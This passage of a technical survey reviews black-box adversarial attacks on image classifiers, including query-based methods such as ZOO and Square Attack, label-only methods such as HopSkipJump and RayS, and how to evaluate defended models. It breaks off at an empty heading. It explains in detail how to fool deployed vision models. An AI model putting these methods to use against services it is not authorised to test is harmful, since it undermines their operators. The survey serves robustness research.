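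On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with 150 images, allowing 1,500 iterations per image in the 32×32×3 space. This required up to 384,000 queries per image, fewer than estimating one full gradient would take. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of the images, taking about 20 minutes each, while the white-box attack succeeded on all of them. ZOO's mean L2 distortion was 1.20, about three times the white-box figure of 0.37, but they found the altered images visually indistinguishable from the originals. They included no surrogate baseline because they considered training a surrogate for such a large network impractical.

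The ZOO paper tested the full set of techniques on a single photograph of a bagel, chosen because the untargeted attack had failed on it. Inception-v3 classified the photograph as "bagel" with 97% confidence and gave the target class, "grand piano", 0.0006%. ZOO first reached the target at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It took 17,403 iterations without importance sampling, and had not succeeded after 20,000 without gradually enlarging the search space.

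At the end, "grand piano" was the top class with a score of just over 0.6%, and "bagel" was just below it. The attack stops lowering the margin once the classes tie, so it does not go on to raise the network's confidence in the new label. A service that refused to answer below a threshold such as 10% confidence would have rejected this image. A single image is also weak evidence of how much each technique contributes in general.

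### AutoZOOM and the cost of a step

*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) kept ZOO's objective but replaced its gradient estimate. The attack changes all the numbers in the coarse pattern at once, along one random direction, so it needs two queries per step instead of 256. Once it has found an adversarial example, it averages over more directions to reduce the distortion, but using more than four gave little further benefit.

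The AutoZOOM experiments also included a search space learned by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. The attack searches over the compressed form, and the decoder turns the result into a full-size change. A decoder trained on photographs should produce changes shaped like parts of real objects, which may mislead a classifier more easily than arbitrary patterns. Training the autoencoder requires no queries to the target model.

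Tu and colleagues compared the attacks on 50 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target class. ZOO succeeded on 76% of them and needed an average of 2.2 million queries to reach its first success. AutoZOOM succeeded on all 50, averaging 13,525 queries with the learned decoder and 14,229 with plain enlargement, so the decoder used only about 5% fewer queries. Searching a smaller space mattered much more, since AutoZOOM could not succeed within 200,000 queries at full resolution.

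Most of the gain over ZOO came with the new estimator, since both attacks searched a space of 3,072 numbers. Yet theory gives little reason to expect a 150-fold difference, because the bound on total queries, at least for convex functions, is the same however many directions each step uses. The step size may explain part of the difference. Adam moves each number by roughly a fixed amount, however steep the slope, and both attacks started with 0.002. ZOO needs 6,144 queries to move every number in the pattern once, while AutoZOOM needs two, so AutoZOOM can change the pattern much more with the same number of queries. Consistent with this, AutoZOOM's first successful images had about three times the per-pixel distortion of ZOO's. Tuning the step size separately for each attack would show how much of the difference comes from the estimator itself.

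Raising the initial weight on the attack loss from 0.1 to 10 also cut ZOO's average on MNIST from 35,738 queries to 13,325. The attacker's goal has a larger effect. When any wrong class counted as success, AutoZOOM with plain enlargement needed 1,695 queries on the same ImageNet photographs, about an eighth of its targeted average. ZOO's average fell by a similar factor, to 271,628.

### Fewer queries or less distortion

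Ilyas, Engstrom, Athalye and Lin published another attack based on random directions in 2018. It uses natural evolution strategies, which draw random points around the current input and move towards those with better scores. When the points are Gaussian, this is equivalent to using the averaged gradient estimate for a smoothed function. Tu and colleagues point out that the attack searches at full image resolution.

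In their 2020 primer, Liu and colleagues treat it as sign descent followed by a move back inside the permitted limit, and call it ZO-NES. They compare it on Inception-v3 with ZO-AdaMM, ZO-PSGD and ZO-SMD. ZO-PSGD steps against the gradient estimate and then moves to the nearest permitted point. ZO-SMD generalises this by allowing other measures of distance. The caption gives the number of images as five, but the comparison shows six. Each cell below gives the number of queries used up to the first success, then the L2 distortion at that point.

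| Image | ZO-PSGD | ZO-SMD | ZO-AdaMM | ZO-NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 50 / 111.1 | 140 / 30.1 | 540 / 4.4 | 430 / 28.9 |
| Pug | 130 / 72.3 | 260 / 21.0 | 790 / 4.6 | 830 / 28.7 |
| Cannon | 150 / 87.7 | 350 / 26.0 | 1,710 / 5.7 | 1,080 / 34.6 |
| Armadillo | 210 / 172.7 | 570 / 45.1 | 2,780 / 6.3 | 2,280 / 40.1 |
| Balloon | 5,830 / 35.9 | 15,830 / 10.9 | 32,900 / 7.7 | 15,340 / 51.7 |
| Brambling | 7,640 / 35.2 | 29,980 / 9.0 | 53,300 / 8.1 | 22,110 / 55.0 |

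On the balloon image, ZO-AdaMM used almost six times as many queries as ZO-PSGD, but its final distortion was about a fifth as large. Large steps tend to reach another class quickly but end far past the decision boundary.

A common limit keeps every pixel value within 8/255 of the original, which means the L2 size of the change cannot exceed about 16 on the 0-to-1 scale that the primer uses. ZO-PSGD's balloon, at 35.9, would therefore fail under that limit. ZO-PSGD needed only 210 queries for the armadillo, but the distortion of 172.7 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by a third of the full brightness range.

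More queries do not guarantee less distortion: on the balloon and brambling images, ZO-NES used more queries than ZO-PSGD and left more distortion. Six images and one configuration of each method can illustrate the trade-off, but they are too few to rank the methods.

### Bandits, SimBA and Square Attack

Later attacks either start from a better guess at the gradient or do not estimate it. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proposed the Bandits attack in *Prior Convictions*. It uses the similarities they had found between successive gradients and between neighbouring pixels. The attack keeps its guess at the gradient from one step to the next and corrects it with each new pair of answers. The guess holds one value for each block of neighbouring pixels.

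SimBA changes an image step by step without estimating a gradient. At each step, it picks a pattern from a fixed set, adds it to the image, and queries the model. If the score of the true class falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the pattern. The patterns are orthogonal, so each step changes the image in a new direction. A common version uses smooth waves like those used in JPEG compression.

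Square Attack is also a random search. It changes the colour of a square patch at a random position and keeps the change if the loss, usually the margin, falls. The patches start large and shrink as the search goes on.

In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) ran all three attacks on five undefended ImageNet classifiers, with 100 images for each. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table lists their results for the ordinary untargeted attacks beside the older results.

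| Attack | Test | Limit on the change | Success | Mean cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Inception-v3, 50 images, targeted | None fixed, L2 penalised | 76% | 2,226,405 queries | Tu and colleagues |
| AutoZOOM, plain enlargement | Same | Same | 100% | 14,229 queries | Tu and colleagues |
| AutoZOOM, learned decoder | Same | Same | 100% | 13,525 queries | Tu and colleagues |
| Natural evolution strategies | Inception-v3, 6 images, untargeted | L∞ (L2 reached 29 to 55) | 6 of 6 | 7,012 queries | Liu and colleagues |
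| Bandits | Five classifiers, 500 runs, untargeted | L∞ of 8/255 | 37% | 3,254 iterations | Tariolle and Yger |
| SimBA | Same | Same | 67% | 5,426 iterations | Tariolle and Yger |
| Square Attack, cross-entropy loss | Same | Same | 96% | 1,076 iterations | Tariolle and Yger |

Only rows from the same source are comparable. Tu and colleagues average over successful runs, while Tariolle and Yger count each failed run at its full budget. The goals, models and limits also differ. For example, AutoZOOM's 14,229 queries are for reaching a chosen class, while Square Attack's 1,076 iterations are for reaching any wrong class.

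Comparisons within the 2026 experiment also need care. An iteration of SimBA takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, so its mean of 5,426 iterations is about 8,000 queries. Bandits was limited to 5,000 iterations and the other two attacks to 10,000. To test their own method, Tariolle and Yger also replaced Square Attack's margin loss with cross-entropy, which depends only on the true class's score. This change made the attack weaker.

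### Choosing a target during the attack

Tariolle and Yger wanted to fix a problem they call class drift. Suppose an attack lowers the score for "cat" from 90% to 50%. If the other 40 points go to "fox", the attack has almost succeeded. If they are spread over a hundred classes, no class is close to overtaking "cat". An attack that uses only the true class's score cannot distinguish these cases.

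Their remedy, Opportunistic Target Selection, runs an ordinary untargeted attack for a few iterations, then picks the wrong class with the highest score and targets it for the rest of the run. They compared this with the ordinary attack and with an "oracle" version that targets, from the start, the class the ordinary attack eventually reaches. They tested all three versions of three attacks on five classifiers with 100 images, for a total of 4,500 runs.

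On ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the change raised SimBA's success rate from 43% to 70% and Square Attack's from 81% to 94%, both within a percentage point of the oracle. The choice of class was essential, as targeting a wrong class picked at random reduced the success rate to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack. The exploration phase mattered much less. In a test with a larger budget, SimBA succeeded 80% of the time with exploration and 79% when it targeted the runner-up class on the unaltered image from the start.

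Bandits did not benefit. Its success rate went from 37% to 34% across the five classifiers, and from 49% to 41% on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, though no difference was statistically significant. Tariolle and Yger explain that Bandits' gradient estimate already gives it a direction to follow. That is plausible, but Bandits worked poorly in this experiment to begin with. It failed on more than half the images even for AlexNet, a 2012 network that Square Attack fooled every time. The negative result may be due as much to this configuration as to gradient estimation in general.

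Square Attack's gain from target selection also largely disappears with its standard margin loss. In a test on ResNet-50 with 15,000 iterations, target selection raised the success rate from 85.0% to 98.0% with cross-entropy loss but left it at 98.7% with margin loss. This makes sense because the margin already includes the score of the strongest wrong class and updates it at every step. Target selection is therefore most useful for attacks such as SimBA that do not use a margin, and a tester running Square Attack can keep the default loss.

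### Surrogates as guides

A tester can also use a surrogate to decide which queries to make. CGAttack learns from surrogate models what successful perturbations tend to look like, then adjusts part of what it learned using the target's outputs. MCGAttack trains a generator on many surrogate tasks so it can adapt to a new target after a few queries. DIFAttack trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images and searches only over the features that make an image adversarial.

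*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) compared these attacks with a limit of 100 queries per image. On ResNet-50, MCGAttack succeeded on 82.6% of images, and its successful attacks took 4.2 queries on average. ZOO could not have completed one iteration with 100 queries.

But MCGAttack's success rate fell to 23.8% on Swin, which is a transformer, unlike ResNet-50. CGAttack fell from 44.0% to 19.5% and DIFAttack from 46.7% to 23.9%. Surrogates probably help most when they resemble the target, and an outsider may not know whether they do. MCGAttack also needed about 19 hours of training before its first attack, which query counts leave out.

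### Occlusions and natural edits

The attacks in the large table make many small changes across the image. Two papers from 2026 use attacks that search over visible changes instead, and the number of queries these attacks need depends heavily on which changes are allowed.

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of the image with thin coloured rectangles that look like scratches. The attack samples 25 rectangles, queries the model with each, and keeps the one that lowers the true class's score most. After adding enough rectangles, it tries replacing them one at a time. Replacement helps most when little of the image may change. With a nominal limit of 1% of the pixels, it raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 84.6%.

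With a nominal limit of 2% and 10,000 queries, the standard version fooled ResNet-50 on 98.4% of images, with an average of 796 queries. Gupta and colleagues reran two earlier patch attacks on the same hardware and images:

| Attack | Success | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

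STROKE is much faster than IMPACT but uses only slightly fewer queries. IMPACT's published average for this setting was 1,044 queries, and rerunning the attack changed this average by about 20%, far more than the 5% difference between IMPACT and STROKE in the rerun.

STROKE also has a looser limit on area. It stops adding rectangles when the average coverage over all the images, including those it has already solved, reaches 2%. If it solves half of them at 0.5% coverage, the others can reach 3.5% before it stops. The hardest images can therefore receive the largest changes, which makes the success rate difficult to compare with those of attacks that apply the limit to each image.

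Targeted attacks remained much harder. With the same nominal limit and 10,000 queries, STROKE reached the chosen class on 43.0% of images for ResNet-50, below IMPACT's published 57.8%. Its success rate was 80.0% on VGG-16 and 70.8% on the transformer ViT-B/16.

Song and colleagues dropped limits on pixel changes. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack uses a language model that can read images to propose three ordinary edits: a new background, different weather, and a new material or colour. An image editor makes each edit, and the attack queries the classifier with the results. It then combines the best edit with the others, keeps any combination that brings the classifier closer to an error, and shows the language model which edits worked before asking for more.

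Within 100 queries, this attack succeeded on 94.1% of images for ResNet-50 and 89.3% for Swin. Successful runs averaged about 9 queries for ResNet-50 and 13 for Swin. The search needs few queries because each one tests a meaningful change to the whole scene, such as fog or a snowy background, and the language model and the editor supply most of the knowledge about which changes are plausible.

The new attack may change images far more than MCGAttack or CGAttack, so these results do not show that it searches more efficiently. A separate vision network scored how similar the attacked images were to the originals, from 0 to 1. For Swin, the new attack's images scored 0.78, compared with 0.96 for CGAttack and 0.94 for MCGAttack.

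The edits may also change an image so much that its original label is no longer correct. The language model that proposes the edits also checks whether the main object is still recognisable. If it accepts an image in which the object is unrecognisable, a reasonable answer by the classifier is counted as a successful attack. Human labels on a sample of the edited images would be a better check.

Song and colleagues then reused the edit instructions on 21,500 other photographs of the same classes, without further search. With instructions found by attacking Swin, Swin misclassified 36.7% of the new images and ResNet-50 misclassified 49.5%. With instructions produced without the guided search, the error rates were 27.5% and 33.4%. The search added about 9 percentage points for Swin and 16 for ResNet-50. The remaining errors could come from the classifiers' difficulty with edited images in general,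 or from photographs they would have misclassified even without the edits.

### What average query counts hide

An attack that gives up on difficult images gets a lower average query count if the average includes only successful runs. Tariolle and Yger count failures at the full query budget in their averages, so we can calculate the size of this effect by removing the failures to get the average for the successes.

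| Attack | Success | Mean iterations, failures at full budget | Mean iterations, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 37% | 3,254 | about 310 |
| Square Attack, cross-entropy loss | 96% | 1,076 | about 720 |
| SimBA | 67% | 5,426 | about 3,170 |

Bandits looks more than twice as fast as Square Attack when only successes are counted, but it fails on most of the images. The low figure also suggests that Bandits rarely succeeded late in a run, so its smaller budget probably wasn't the main reason for its poor result.

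Counting failures at the full budget has a different drawback, because the average then depends on the budget the tester chose. For STROKE on ResNet-50 with the 1% limit, doubling the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised the success rate from 90.0% to 92.8% and the average from 1,045 queries to 1,469. The attack was no less efficient with the larger budget, but about half of the second average comes from the 7.2% of images on which it failed.

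The median number of iterations over successful runs can also rise when an attack improves. Target selection raised the success rate of Square Attack with cross-entropy from 85% to 98%, but the median rose from 335 iterations to 756 because the additional successes were on images that took more iterations.

Even if every run succeeds, a few difficult images can dominate the mean query count. In the primer's comparison, ZO-AdaMM used a mean of 15,337 queries per image and a median of 2,245. The balloon and brambling images account for 94% of its queries, and without them the mean would be 1,455.

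The choice of model matters just as much, and which model is harder to attack depends on the attack. SimBA had similar success rates on ResNet-50 (43% of images) and ViT-B/16 (46%), but Square Attack with cross-entropy succeeded on 81% of images for ResNet-50 and all images for ViT-B/16. A low success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids most of these problems, because it shows failures and slow successes together. With Square Attack, a tester interested in small budgets also has to run the attack separately for each one, because its schedule for shrinking the patches depends on the total budget. The first 1,000 queries of a 10,000-query run use larger patches than a 1,000-query run does.

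## Attack experiments with labels only

Attacks such as AutoZOOM and Square Attack check whether a small change to an image changes a confidence score. A service can withhold these scores by returning only the predicted class. Since 2017, researchers have developed attacks that need only this class label, and their experiments show how much protection a service gains by hiding its scores.

### Why small changes carry no information

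A small change to an image rarely alters its label, so a gradient estimated from labels is almost always zero. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that the usual margin loss becomes a step function when labels replace scores. It is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary, where the model's label changes.

Near the model's decision boundary, a single label is enough to tell which side a point lies on. Label-only attacks therefore start with an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Because the image is misclassified from the start and more queries reduce its distortion, researchers often report the median distortion after a given number of queries.

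### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradient estimate. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted attack starts from any image that the model assigns to the target class. Each step has two parts:

1. Move the image in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same, and query the model.
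2. If the label is still wrong, move the image slightly towards the original and query again. Keep the result if the label remains wrong.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways move, about half of these moves should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the moves are too long, so the attack shortens them. It stops when it can no longer move towards the original.

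In tests by Brendel's group on 250 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. The median was 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, both white-box attacks. Cheng and colleagues objected that Brendel's group had not tuned the weight that the Carlini–Wagner attack puts on misclassification. When they tuned it for each image, the attack reached an average L2 distortion of 1.94 on ResNet-50, compared with 3.77 for the Boundary Attack after about 261,000 queries.

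### Turning labels into distances

Cheng and colleagues proposed the OPT attack, which replaces the flat loss with a function g that has a useful slope. For a direction θ, g(θ) is the distance from the original image to the nearest point along θ where the label changes. The attack looks for the direction that minimises g.

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance 1 from the original. Then g is 1 in the direction straight towards the boundary, 1.41 at 45 degrees from that direction, and 2 at 60 degrees. Turning from 60 degrees to 59 reduces g to 1.94, so a small turn produces a measurable improvement even though the label changes abruptly at the boundary.

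The tester finds g by binary search. If the boundary lies on an interval of length 2, one query at the midpoint shows which half contains it. Eleven queries reduce the interval to 2/2,048, which locates the boundary to within 0.001. Binary search can miss the nearest crossing if the line crosses the boundary several times, so OPT first checks points at regular intervals along a new direction.

OPT then applies the ordinary two-point gradient estimate to g, averaged over 20 random directions. It has to measure the distance to the boundary separately for each direction. Since the new distance is usually close to the old one, OPT first searches in steps of 1%, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. At a distance of 2 and an accuracy of 0.001, this takes at least seven queries per direction, while a tester with access to scores would need one.

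On ResNet-50, OPT reached an average distortion of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after about 123,000. OPT had no such advantage in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where its distortion after about 141,000 queries was 0.237 and the Boundary Attack's was 0.221.

The method does not need the model's gradient, so Cheng and colleagues could also use it to attack boosted decision trees trained on MNIST. The average distortion was 0.61 after 5,125 queries and 0.55 after 32,230.

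### One query per direction

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Sign-OPT* that the search needs only the sign of the change in g along a direction, not its size, and that a single query is enough to find the sign.

In the flat example, suppose the current direction is at 60 degrees, so the boundary is 2 away. The tester queries a point at distance 2 along a direction of 59 degrees. This point lies 2 × cos 59° = 1.03 towards the boundary, which is far enough to cross it, so the label changes and the new direction is better. At 61 degrees the point reaches only 0.97, so the label stays the same and the direction is worse.

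Sign-OPT checks whether each of 200 random directions shortens the distance, adds up those that do, subtracts the others, and turns θ towards the result. It then measures g accurately once before the next round.

Ignoring the size of each change and using only its sign makes the gradient estimate surprisingly little worse. If the directions are Gaussian, there are far fewer of them than input values, and no signs are wrong, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient is 2/π, or about 64%, of what exact slopes would give. A tester can make up for this with about 57% more directions. That takes far fewer queries than using seven or more for each direction, which helps explain why Cheng and colleagues needed five to ten times fewer queries than earlier attacks.

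The attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), usually called HopSkipJump, finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search and queries random points around it. It adds the directions that lead to a wrong label and subtracts those that lead back to the original one. The sum approximates the boundary's normal, the direction that crosses it at right angles.

For example, let the boundary be the vertical line x₁ = 1, with the wrong class to its right. From a point on the line, the direction (0.6, 0.8) leads to the wrong class and (−0.8, 0.6) leads to the original class. Adding the first, subtracting the second and dividing by two gives (0.7, 0.1), about 8 degrees from the true normal, (1, 0).

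HopSkipJump steps along this estimate into the wrong class, halving the step until the label is wrong. It then uses binary search to move back towards the original image until it meets the boundary. The search always stops slightly on the wrong-class side, so most of the points sampled nearby can have wrong labels too. The attack therefore subtracts the average label from each label before forming the sum, as users of REINFORCE subtract a baseline from each reward.

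Cheng and colleagues argue that Sign-OPT's estimate has lower variance than HopSkipJump's because it compares two points instead of using one. Comparing two points helps less than usual at the boundary, where the margin is zero and there is no large constant to remove. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two attacks needed similar numbers of queries, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with less distortion.

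HopSkipJump's published settings also depend on the model accepting unrounded images. Each nearby point differs from the current image by the current distance from the original divided by the number of input values. For a 224×224 colour image at a distance of 10, the change to the whole image is about 0.00007. If the tester has to upload 8-bit files, rounding erases almost all of this change.

### Distortion at a fixed number of queries

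Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and OPT on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. The table gives median L2 distortions.

| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | OPT | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
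| | OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | OPT | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump performed best throughout, but its task was much harder when the attacker had to make the model predict a specific wrong class rather than any wrong class. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, the distortion in these targeted attacks was 13 times that in untargeted ones.

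The Sign-OPT experiments used 100 images from each data set and larger budgets for ImageNet. These are the untargeted L2 distortions on ResNet-50:

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| OPT | 83.85 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

These figures are probably medians, although the original table labels them as averages. The text treats them as medians, and exactly half of Sign-OPT's images had a distortion below 3.0 after 30,000 queries, which fits a median of 2.99. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached 1.51 on the same test. On CIFAR-10, the white-box attack reached 0.25, while Sign-OPT reached 0.26 after 4,000 queries and 0.13 after 12,000, so a label-only search can beat a standard white-box attack if it has enough queries.

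The two tables give inconsistent results for the older attacks. The Boundary Attack's median on ResNet-50 was 2.71 after 20,000 queries in one paper and 17.40 after 30,000 in the other. Different starting images or pixel scales could explain this, and either would make it misleading to rank HopSkipJump against Sign-OPT by comparing the tables.

### RayS and discrete search

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT performed best under L2 limits, but much of the robustness literature uses L∞. Chen and Gu (2020) designed RayS to search for perturbations under L∞ limits. The strongest of these tend to change every pixel value by the full amount allowed, so RayS searches only directions in which each entry is +1 or −1. This still leaves 2^d possible directions for an image with d values.

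RayS starts by brightening every value equally and measures the distance to the boundary. It then reverses the sign of one block of values at a time, moving from large blocks to smaller ones. It tests each new direction with one query at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still correct, the boundary must be farther away along that direction, and RayS drops it. Otherwise, it measures the new, shorter distance by binary search. If the current distance is 0.1, measuring the new one to within 0.001 takes about seven more queries.

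The search has no step size or smoothing radius to tune. It also suits 8-bit files better than HopSkipJump does, because it changes every pixel value by the same visible amount.

Chen and Gu report how often each attack stayed within a fixed L∞ limit, rather than median distortions. They used 1,000 images per model and up to 10,000 queries per image.

| Model | L∞ limit | OPT | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS | RayS, median queries |
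|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 0.3 | 20.9% | 62.8% | 91.2% | 100% | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.031 | 31.0% | 60.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 343.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 14.2% | 36.0% | 19.9% | 99.8% | 296 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 21.9% | 39.9% | 23.7% | 98.9% | 370 |

HopSkipJump's 19.9% success rate on ResNet-50 is hard to reconcile with its own paper, which reports a median L∞ distortion of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after only 5,000 queries. More than half of the images therefore had distortions well within 0.05. RayS's near-perfect success is informative in itself, but its lead on ImageNet may depend on how Chen and Gu ran HopSkipJump.

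### Newer label-only attacks

Most recent attacks use one of these two designs but waste fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) keeps the discrete directions of RayS but avoids measuring exact distances. It queries two candidate directions at the same distance. If only one changes the label, the attack keeps that direction. If both do, it shortens the distance until the results differ or it reaches a step limit. The attack outperformed four earlier label-only methods on six ImageNet models.

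Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that searches like RayS gradually recover the signs of the gradient. Trying sign patterns at random would be impractical. For a CIFAR-10 image, their bound gives about 15 trillion patterns for an even chance of finding one with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the gradient. The bound is loose, but a normal approximation still gives almost 50 million. Reversing the signs of whole blocks of pixels works better because the gradient is often similar at neighbouring pixels. If its sign varies within a block, though, reversing the block helps at some pixels and harms at others, and the effects partly cancel.

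Their attack, DPAttack, reduces this problem by starting from a smooth pattern, which it builds from the frequencies in the original image without using any queries. It then reverses regions that follow the pattern, rather than blocks of equal size. Liu and colleagues report higher success than earlier label-only attacks, particularly with few queries, on ordinary models, adversarially trained models and CLIP, a model that links images with text.

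*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the gradient estimation approach behind OPT and Sign-OPT, and one version also uses guesses from surrogate models. The paper reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a CLIP-based model. For targeted attacks, *GuidedRay* (2026) uses reference images of the target class and no surrogate. RayS remains a common baseline, which is why *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) includes it alongside ADBA.

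### The measured effect of withholding scores

Chen and Gu made the most direct comparison between access levels. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist adversarial examples, using 1,000 images, an L∞ limit of 0.031 and at most 40,000 queries. Each figure is the model's accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The last column gives the best of four white-box runs.

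| Training method | No attack | Sign-OPT (labels) | HopSkipJump (labels) | RayS (labels) | Square Attack (scores) | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 85.1% | 76.8% | 54.0% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 84.0% | 71.6% | 57.3% | 56.1% | 55.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 88.2% | 66.6% | 42.5% | 58.2% | 57.9% |
| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 87.1% | 70.0% | 44.5% | 55.3% | 54.8% |
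| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 84.2% | 70.5% | 46.9% | 69.0% | 68.9% |

On the first two models, hiding the scores preserved only 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. The choice of label-only attack mattered much more. A tester who tried only HopSkipJump on the adversarially trained model would have concluded that hiding the scores preserved 24 points.

On the other three models, RayS found more errors than the attacks with greater access. Chen and Gu suggest that the losses used by those attacks are poor measures of how close an image is to being misclassified, while RayS measures the distance to the boundary directly. Hiding scores can't protect these models from RayS because it needs only labels, and a tester who has scores can run it alongside other attacks.

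On an adversarially trained MNIST model, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries and an L∞ limit of 0.3, compared with 7.4% for a white-box attack. Both rates are low because the model is robust under that limit. Lacking the model's scores made no visible difference to HopSkipJump's success rate.

It is less clear whether the gap between label-only and score-based attacks has narrowed since 2020. ADBA and DPAttack improved on other label-only attacks, but score-based attacks have improved too. On adversarially trained models, the gap was already small at 40,000 queries, so any recent progress probably matters more at small budgets, where label-only attacks are at the greatest disadvantage. A label-only attack may use eleven queries to locate the boundary along just one direction, while a tester with scores can learn something from each query. Measuring the gap at small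 budgets would require running the best current attack of each kind on the same images with 100 or 1,000 queries.

These experiments don't give a single multiplier for how many more queries an attack needs without scores. Along a single direction, OPT's distance measurements take at least seven times as many queries as a score, while the sign methods need close to one query, plus the searches needed to return to the boundary. Better algorithms have also made up for much of the lost information. HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distortion of 0.84 on ResNet-50 with 20,000 labels, while ZOO reached a mean of 1.20 on Inception-v3 with scores and up to 384,000 queries. The networks and averages differ, but ZOO, the older attack, had far more information.

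RayS fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images within 10,000 queries, so hiding scores doesn't prevent untargeted attacks on undefended classifiers. It offers more protection against an attacker who needs a particular wrong class or can make only a few dozen queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that a service could also return "unknown" when its confidence is low. This would hide the original boundary, but an attacker could treat "unknown" as a failed attempt and search for the boundary of the wrong class instead, which would require a larger change to the image.

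## Experiments on defended models

Attacks such as Square Attack and RayS fool almost every undefended image classifier, so researchers also run them on models built to resist attack, where the results are harder to interpret.

### What an attack can prove

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and a search finds adversarial examples for 300 of those 900. The model fails on these 300 and on the 100 it already misclassified, so its robust accuracy is at most 60%. It could be much lower, because this was only one search with one budget, and a better search might find adversarial examples for all of the other 600 images.

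Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since failing to break an image does not prove that the model is robust on it. Running several attacks tightens the bound if they succeed on different images. If another attack also breaks 300 images, including 100 that the first did not, the two together break 400 and the bound falls to 50%.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe the problem in terms of adversarial risk, the average loss when an attacker replaces every input with the worst permitted version. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers measure the loss under a particular attack. That loss is never higher than the true risk, and they call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. For any robustness test, they suggest asking whether the attack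 would have found adversarial examples if the model had them.

### Gradient masking

A model can have high obscurity because its gradients are useless to an attacker. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, a defence might round each input value to the nearest 0.1 before the model sees it. The output then changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A white-box attack that follows the gradient stays at its starting point, even though adversarial examples still exist.

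A query attack with a large enough smoothing radius can still make progress against a model that rounds its input. If the loss equals the input rounded to one decimal place, it is 0.3 at 0.32 and 0.5 at 0.52. The loss changes by 0.2 over a distance of 0.2, so the estimated slope is 1, the same as without rounding.

A query attack can be used to check a white-box test, because someone with the weights can also query the model and so can do everything an outsider can. If a query attack fools the model on more images than a white-box attack at the same perturbation limit, the white-box test was faulty. By this rule, the white-box tests overstated the robustness of three of the five CIFAR-10 networks that Chen and Gu attacked with RayS.

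*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this among five signs of masked gradients. Another is that a single gradient step works better than many small ones, which suggests that the longer search gets stuck. Masking is also likely if random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, or if the success rate does not rise when the attack is allowed to change the picture much more. The last sign is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change, when it could replace the picture entirely.

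The absence of these signs is weaker evidence. A query attack may fail to beat a white-box attack because the gradients are sound, or because the query attack is weak.

### The defences that fell in 2018

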